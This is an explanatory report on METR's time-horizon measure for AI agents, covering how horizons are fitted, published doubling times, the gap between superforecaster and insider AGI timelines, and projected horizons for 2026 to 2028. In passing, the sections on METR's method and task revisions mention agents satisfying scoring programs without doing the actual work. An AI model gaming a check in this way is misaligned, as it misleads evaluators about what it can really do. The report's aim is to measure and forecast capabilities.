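# AI agent time horizons as a test of AGI timelines: checkpoints for 2026 to 2028 and how far forecasters should update

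## What a time horizon measures and why two groups of forecasters read it differently

An AI agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, expressed in human working time. An agent here is a language model that has tools such as a command line and works through a task in many steps on its own. If an agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people four hours, it has a 50% horizon of four hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and publishes the main series of results. The horizon of the best agents has doubled every few months, and forecasters use this trend as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means AI that can do nearly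 all the intellectual work that people do.

The two groups of forecasters draw very different dates from time horizons. In spring 2026, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions across many subjects, gave 2047 as their median year for AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

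The same rising curve can support both dates because the data so far do not determine how it will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to METR's results, and they match the past equally well but diverge strongly afterwards. A researcher on the original work, writing for METR (2026), points out that one well-known forecasting model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, which is about the distance between the two groups. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They add that nobody knows what horizon such a system would need,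 or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### How METR builds a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026, TH1.1, has roughly 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. One example, from the plain-language review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a human specialist about eight hours. Few tasks are that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to only 31. In November 2026, Kinniment,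 Shetty and colleagues updated the series in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used a further collection, TH2, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR then hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), compared with five hours using an ordinary average. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

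This calculation leaves out failed human attempts, which is open to objection because a person who gives up after six hours has provided some evidence of how long the task is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included these attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The level of any one horizon is therefore much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow.

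METR then places the model in a scaffold, software that supplies the tools and manages the loop of actions, and runs it several times on each task, since the same agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. METR usually did eight runs per task, though its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and they check that the agent's text budget was large enough.

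What remains is to turn a thousand or more passes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log2(t / h50)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, h50 is the 50% horizon, and b is a slope. The larger b is, the faster success falls with each doubling of task length. (METR writes the curve with the natural logarithm, so its slope is b divided by 0.693.) The fitting procedure finds the values of h50 and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task from a large family gets less weight, so that twenty near-copies of one problem cannot dominate the fit.

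Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | log2(t / h50) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −3 | 86% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8. At that point the exponential term equals 1/4, so log2(t / h50) is −1.386 / 0.6, or −2.31, and t is 4 hours × 2^−2.31, about 48 minutes. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour 48 minutes. The usual chart would show both agents at the same height, even though the second would be far more dependable on short work.

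Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so results on short tasks affect the estimated success rate on long ones, and vice versa. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise the model's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Without the occasional failures on short tasks, a steeper curve fitted best, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

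The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the line was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings thus required smaller gains in ability than later ones.

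### What a horizon does not mean

The four hours in a four-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run all night on a task a person would finish in twenty minutes, and this would not lengthen its horizon.

A 2-hour horizon is measured on tasks that come mainly from software work, so it does not mean that an agent can do half of all 2-hour jobs. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For visual computer use, where the agent has to read a screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The people who were timed also start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "2-hour task" in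 a fraction of that time. Real jobs are also messier, with unclear goals and other people involved.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So even within METR's own collection, a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each task of about that length, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the other half.

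Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes a model's score as "the longest task that the model can complete", although the same page later describes the procedure correctly. The shorthand is misleading because an agent can complete some long tasks and still fail some much shorter ones. The invented agent in the table above completes nearly a quarter of 16-hour tasks but fails one in seven half-hour tasks.

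Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish within an hour. METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split up this way. One example is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

That rule is clear enough for work that takes a day but hard to apply to work that takes a year. Most human projects of several months involve colleagues and managers, and as of January 2026 METR had no tasks in which the agent dealt with a person over several exchanges. METR asks which worker an agent with a 3-year horizon could replace, one who gets ordinary feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. The definition of a time horizon did not settle this. When forecasters extend the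 curve to months and years, what a horizon means is partly a matter of choice.

### The two camps

Organisers choose generalist forecasters for their accuracy across many subjects, whether or not they work on AI. Their most recent published dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter definition, in which the system beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens,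 a median year of 2047. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%) and an unconditional median some years later.

Insiders are AI company staff, AI researchers and specialist forecasters who work closely with evidence from the companies. The most explicit recent dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The 35 to 65% chance before 2028 applies to their milestone nearer to AGI, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

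The insiders forecast an earlier date despite setting a higher performance bar, since beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks. The LEAP definition also requires a cost ceiling, a commercial release and the agreement of a majority of panellists. Each of these could delay the date, but they seem unlikely to delay it by twenty years. Timing also explains some of the difference, since the superforecasters answered six months earlier and nobody has published what they would answer now.

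The insiders now weigh time horizons differently than they did a few months ago. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called the time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws. But the largest single reason for the change in their forecasts in November was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A horizon that falls short in 2027 would therefore count against only part of the insiders' case.

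Many forecasters fit neither group. The LEAP panel's experts include leading AI scientists and people from industry, so many of them are insiders by occupation, yet their median year is 2050, later than the superforecasters'. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies warn of. Metaculus, which pools predictions from the public, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotics, so its dates are hard to compare with the others. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows named forecasters, including Peter Wildeford and Eli Lifland, under a rough common definition that most purely cognitive labour can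 be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

The two camps can be judged partly on their record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and benchmark scores over 18 months are weak evidence about a forecast for the 2040s. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same period, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents handle far shorter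 tasks in real research than the extrapolated curve implies.

### What makes a checkpoint informative

A checkpoint is a horizon and a date, fixed in advance, to compare with a later measurement. It can shift opinion between the camps only if they assign it different probabilities. Suppose insiders give some horizon a 90% chance of arriving on time and generalists give it 80%. If it arrives on time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and an observer who began undecided between the camps should now put 53% on the insiders' view. If the probabilities had been 80% and 20%, the ratio would be 4 and the observer would move to 80%. A checkpoint that both camps expect to be met can still be informative if it is missed. With the 90% and 80% forecasts, a miss is twice as probable on the generalists' view, so the observer would drop to 33% on the insiders' view.

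The LEAP survey question on the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026 is a poor checkpoint. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, so a result near 3 hours could not show which group's forecast was better. METR published such a result on May 8, three days before the survey closed, measuring an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A threshold of 5 or 6 hours would have been more useful. It was well above the generalists' median, and the horizon would reach about that length by the end of the year if it doubled every four months from the 1.5 hours measured when the survey opened.

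Forecasters with very different AGI dates can give similar odds on the horizon. A generalist may expect the curve to keep rising just as steeply and still say 2047, because they think benchmark tasks leave out most of what makes work difficult. A horizon checkpoint is weak evidence against that view, so the evidence has to come from messier tasks or from the workplace.

Fixing a checkpoint beforehand matters because a horizon depends on choices that look equally defensible once the result is in. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes using all tasks and at 7 hours 11 minutes using only those it had kept private. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Someone who wanted the trend to hold, or to break, could pick the choices that favored that result. A usable checkpoint therefore includes the horizon, the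 date, the task collection, the success rate, and whether unreleased models count.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, recounted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, shows the benefit of writing down a range as well. Cotra's median for the best 50% horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its series in February. After correcting the fitting mistake in early March, METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, one doubling short of Cotra's median with almost ten months of the year left.

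## Choosing the starting value and the doubling time

Projecting a time horizon requires a starting value and a doubling time. If the starting value is double what it should be, every later figure is doubled too. An error in the doubling time compounds instead: over two years, a 4-month doubling time gives six doublings and a 7-month doubling time gives about three and a half, so the two projected horizons end up roughly a factor of six apart. Published doubling times range from about three to seven months, although nearly all of them come from METR's own data.

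### The measured series

The table follows METR's series from GPT-4 to the models in its November 2026 update.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 37 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | – |
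| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (first 5 h 20 min) | 2.7–10.4 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (first 14.5 h) | 5.3–66 h | 1 h 3 min (before correction) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | by May 2026 | about 17 h | outside the reliable range | 3 h 6 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about 40 h | – | – |

The 50% horizons and intervals up to GPT-5 come from METR's TH1.1 release in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, so the change of tasks alone added more than an hour. The later figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

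Two models have a second figure because METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. The mistake was in the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape, and correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models more than those for earlier ones (METR, 2026). The doubling times METR had calculated in January were therefore slightly too short. The frontier time horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and the largest cut, 20%, removes only a third of a doubling, so a doubling time of 131 days would become 138 at most.

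The very wide interval for Opus 4.6 was a sign that TH1.1 was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. TH1.1 has few long tasks and none above 30 hours, so a handful of results determines where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated by the end of February. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. We can therefore conclude little more from the 17 hours in the table than that Mythos probably has a longer time horizon than Opus 4.6.

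After Mythos, the series had no new entries for six months. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were public but had no published horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Kinniment and colleagues published new figures on November 20, 2026, in an update whose title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The value for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is the least precise in the table. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is a journalist's rounding, presumably of the 50% horizon, since METR's main chart shows that measure. A work week is 40 hours, but "about a work week" could equally mean 33 or 48.

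### From TH1.1 to TH2

METR has changed how it measures time horizons twice. The original task collection, TH1, was released in March 2025 and had 170 tasks. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Doubling the number of long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

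The human times behind the long tasks did not improve in the same way. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1. In TH1.1, it had usable human times for 5 of 31 such tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Estimates are less common across the whole collection, where Fithian counts 29% of tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. But most tasks in the collection are short, and the horizons of current models depend on the long ones.

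TH2 continues in the same direction with much longer tasks, and a few of its open-ended tasks test judgement. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges that most human times in the new collection are estimates. Measuring a 40-hour horizon requires such tasks, because the tasks in TH1.1 all take less than 30 hours. Timing people on them is expensive. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task in TH1.1, and four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled labour, or nearly a work month to time one task.

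How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If the estimators overestimate the length of every task by 50%, all horizons are 50% too high but the doubling time is unchanged. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the trend looks too steep. Suppose the frontier appears to go from 4 hours to 40 in a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. If people would need only 27 hours for the "40-hour" tasks and the 4-hour figure is right, the doubling time was actually 4.4 months. An error of that kind could explain the entire difference between the fastest and slowest pace that counts as an unbroken trend.

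METR may also have introduced an error in the other direction by giving the hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the published data, and has asked METR for the data. The same reanalysis found that accounting for uncertainty in human times widens the intervals for individual models by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

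### Why published doubling times differ

The next table lists METR's doubling times, with the period and tasks used to estimate each. The last column shows the horizon each doubling time implies for November 20, 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in late November 2025.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 3.6× | 18 h |
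| From 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 4.6× | 22 h |
| From 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9× | 33 h |
| From 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | 10× | 49 h |
| From 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17× | 81 h |
| To November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 months | 10× | – |

The first row is the seven-month doubling time, which METR rounds up from 196 days (about six and a half months). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the figure in March 2025. It comes from a historical fit that starts with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds. The figure still describes the fitted period accurately, but it is a poor guide to the present because most of that period is before 2024.

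Later starting dates give shorter doubling times. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third, from 165 days to 109 on the TH1 tasks and from 131 to 89 on the TH1.1 tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of roughly 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. These figures look like a steady speed-up, although a single year contains only a few record-setting models.

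With the dates held fixed, switching from TH1 to TH1.1 shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 or from 109 to 89. The models' capabilities did not change, but METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% and 11% for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. Over the 32 months between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones.

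METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but found that this explained relatively little of the change. The new estimate of 131 days is within the earlier estimate's uncertainty interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept most of the old ones. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it attributed to the lack of a rigid selection rule.

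When the published doubling time fell from seven months to 131 days in January 2026, a little more than half of the change (measured on a ratio scale) came from new tasks and the rest from dropping the years before 2023. The drop therefore mostly reflects a change in how the doubling time was measured rather than faster AI progress.

### How much of the acceleration is real

If horizons had grown at one steady exponential rate, the choice of starting date would change the estimated doubling time only through noise. The actual change is large, seemingly both because growth has sped up and because something about the scale exaggerates the speedup.

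The scale is responsible for much of the 89-day figure. The frontier hardly moved for a year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. A fit that begins in 2024 therefore begins at the foot of a climb, and the first part of that climb runs through Fithian's nearly flat range from 2 to 30 minutes, where doublings were cheap. Comparing record-setting models in pairs gives a rough idea of the effect:

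- from Claude 3 Opus (4 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour), just under four doublings in a little under a year, or about 3 months each;
- from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours), 2.3 doublings in nine months, or 3.9 months each;
- from Opus 4.5 to the work week of November 2026, 3 doublings in just under a year, again 3.9 months each.

Above the easy range, the time horizon has doubled about every four months for almost two years. The last two figures agree partly by luck, since their intervals are wide and the tasks changed between them. Still, four months is much shorter than the six or seven months per doubling before GPT-4. The easy range cannot explain that difference, because frontier models had passed it by early 2025.

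Evidence from other benchmarks supports a real acceleration in the kind of work that METR measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for a break in the trend on several measures of capability and found acceleration on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, but it had only about a year of data there from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked this way.

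If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, there is reason to expect it to fade, because a company can multiply its spending on a new kind of training many times over only while that training is a small part of its budget. Once the training takes up a sizable share, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued early in 2026 on these grounds that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet. According to Faisal, it gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth per year.

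The strongest evidence for a further speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Progress is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

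The public horizon series does not show a doubled pace. If horizons had doubled every two months since Opus 4.5 instead of every four, the frontier would have doubled about six times by November 2026, to roughly 300 hours, but the reported figure is 40 hours. This does not refute METR's assessment, which concerns one company, while the record horizon may belong to any company's public model. The index also does not have to rise in step with the logarithm of the horizon. But anyone using a two-month doubling time for public models has to explain why a year of measurements shows a much lower horizon than that pace implies.

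### The values to use

The starting value is a 50% horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026, for public models on METR's tasks including TH2. Extrapolating instead from older measurements with published intervals, at four months per doubling, gives 38 hours on that date from Opus 4.5 and 62 hours from Opus 4.6. Forty hours is at the lower end of that range, but it comes from tasks long enough to measure a horizon of that length.

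A reasonable range around the starting value is 20 to 80 hours. METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, and TH2's estimated human times could add to that uncertainty. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of two moves every projected date by four months. The starting date adds a smaller error. METR plots each model at its release date, and the models in the update were public before the update appeared. If the leading model came out two months before the update, the trend line in November would be about 1.4 times higher.

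| Case | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slower trend | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Unbroken trend | 4 months | 8× |
| Faster trend | 3 months | 16× |

A doubling time of four months lies between METR's 131 days (4.3 months) and the November update's 3.6 months. The shorter figure is more recent, and a forecaster could reasonably prefer it. But it may partly reflect the easy doublings of 2024 and the use of estimated times for the longest tasks, and the pairs of models above the easy range imply 3.9 months. The table of doubling times also supports four months, since the 40 hours reported in November fall between the horizons implied by 131 days and 109 days. However, the 40 hours could be off by a factor of two in either direction, so this comparison rules out almost nothing except the historical rate, and that only narrowly.

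Shorter stretches of the record don't help in choosing a doubling time. The horizon doubled every 1.9 months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and about every five months between METR's entries for Mythos in May and Astra in November. The difference is probably due only to measurement error and the timing of releases, not to explosive growth followed by a slowdown.

The slower case uses a doubling time of seven months because AI progress kept to about that pace for years, and because it should return to that pace if the argument about training budgets is right. Progress could be slower than this or stall altogether, but there is no basis in the record for assigning a rate to a stall.

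The faster case uses a doubling time of three months. This is close to the 89 days that METR measured from 2024 onward, the shortest doubling time it has published for a period of more than a year. It also roughly matches the cautious end of the Anthropic assessment, since a pace 1.3 times as fast would shorten a doubling time of four months to 3.1 months.

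## Calculating the horizons to expect at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028

If a horizon doubles at a steady pace, its length after t months is

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the starting horizon and T is the doubling time in months. The exponent t/T is the number of doublings that fit into the period. Take Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early February 2026, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Faisal reports from METR's November update. The 11 months to the end of 2026 hold 11/3.6, or 3.06, doublings, and 12 × 2^3.06 is about 100 hours. The 23 months to the end of 2027 hold 6.4 doublings, which gives about 1,000 hours.

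The table repeats this calculation for two slower paces. A work week here is 40 hours, a work month 167 hours and a work year 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 100 h (2.5 work weeks) | 1,000 h (6 work months) | 10,000 h (5 work years) |
| 7 months | 36 h (0.9 work weeks) | 117 h (2.9 work weeks) | 384 h (2.3 work months) |
| 12 months | 23 h (0.6 work weeks) | 45 h (1.1 work weeks) | 91 h (2.3 work weeks) |

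The 12-month row represents a severe slowdown, to a pace slower than any METR has measured over several years. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 4 at the end of 2026 and 110 at the end of 2028.

The formula can also be solved for the time needed to reach a horizon H, which is T · log2(H/H0). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example from 2025, when OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a 167-hour work month. At 218 days per doubling, a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away, in late 2029. If the horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a work month after 4 × log2(167/40), or 8.2 months, in July 2027.

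### The end-of-2026 checkpoint

The end of 2026 is close enough that the first column can be compared with a measurement. METR's update of November 20 put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. On that date the three paths from February stood at 75, 31 and 21 hours, so Astra was nearer to the seven-month path (31 hours) than to the 3.6-month path (75 hours). Taken literally, the rise from 12 hours to 40 in nine and a half months means a doubling every 5.5 months, which looks like a slowdown.

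This probably isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. If the real horizon was 7.7 hours, the pace since then has been exactly four months per doubling, and METR's estimate from its private tasks alone was even lower. The November figure is also uncertain. Its plausible range of 20 to 80 hours includes the values from all three paths, although the 12-month path only just fits.

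Anyone who set a 100-hour checkpoint in February should expect horizons to fall short of it, because Astra's successors would need 1.3 more doublings from 40 hours in the six weeks between METR's update and December 31. But 40 hours is high compared with other forecasts. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and 40 hours was the upper end of Cotra's own range. Whether 2026 was a fast or slow year for horizons therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster started from Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

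### Starting again from November

The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026, which is 1.35 months before the end of 2026, 13.35 months before the end of 2027 and 25.35 months before the end of 2028.

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (faster trend) | 55 h (1.4 work weeks) | 870 h (5.2 work months) | 14,000 h (7 work years) |
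| 3.6 months | 52 h (1.3 work weeks) | 520 h (3.1 work months) | 5,300 h (2.6 work years) |
| 4 months (unbroken trend) | 50 h (1.3 work weeks) | 400 h (2.4 work months) | 3,200 h (1.6 work years) |
| 7 months (slower trend) | 46 h (1.1 work weeks) | 150 h (3.7 work weeks) | 490 h (2.9 work months) |
| 12 months | 43 h (1.1 work weeks) | 86 h (2.2 work weeks) | 170 h (1 work month) |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the new starting value cuts the projection for the end of 2027 from 1,000 hours to 520, and the one for the end of 2028 from 10,000 to 5,300. This delays the path by about three months, slightly less than one doubling. The projections in the two slower rows rise, because Astra's horizon was already above those paths. Changing the doubling time has a larger effect than changing the starting value, as the last column shows.

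The 40-hour figure is uncertain by a factor of two, and so is every number in the table. The horizon at the end of 2027 could be 200 to 800 hours on the unbroken trend and 75 to 300 hours on the slower one, so the two ranges overlap. Some of this error cancels if METR tests later models on the same tasks, so comparing growth is safer than comparing levels. By the end of 2027, the frontier horizon should be about 10 times its November 2026 value on the unbroken trend and a little under 4 times on the slower one.

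### What would slow the trend

A steady doubling time describes the record without explaining it, and several of the things that could change it are already visible. Forecasters have worked out the effect of computing power, or compute, in the most detail. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 and that OpenAI's compute for research and training did too. Their model makes the horizon depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and more slowly as the easy ideas run out. Once the model settles into a steady state, it reduces to

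growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. If compute starts growing half as fast, the horizon does too, and its doubling time becomes twice as long.

One consequence is that, with the algorithms held fixed, the horizon should rise as a constant power of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a training method. The relationship held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude. The exponent was roughly 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. But they inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and the relationship flattened a little at the highest levels of compute, so they don't treat the result as decisive.

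They then put OpenAI's spending projections into the formula. In these projections, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. A one-month 50% horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies. The delay is greater for longer horizons because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins.

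Those dates already look too late. On the seven-month trend that the paper extends, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have grown to 40 hours by spring 2028, but METR reported about 40 hours in November 2026. The paper's data also show OpenAI's compute growing steadily through 2025, while METR's later fits show horizon growth speeding up during 2024 and 2025. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, it would not have sped up, so something besides compute must have contributed. The model may still correctly predict what happens when compute growth falls.

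Suppose the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028 and horizons respond at once. The trend still gives 400 hours at the end of 2027, but during 2028 the horizon doubles only every eight months and reaches about 1,100 hours by the end of the year instead of 3,200. If the model also includes human researchers as an input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%, which hardly changes the result. Slower compute growth could therefore explain a shortfall at the end of 2027 only if the companies' spending plans fail well before 2028.

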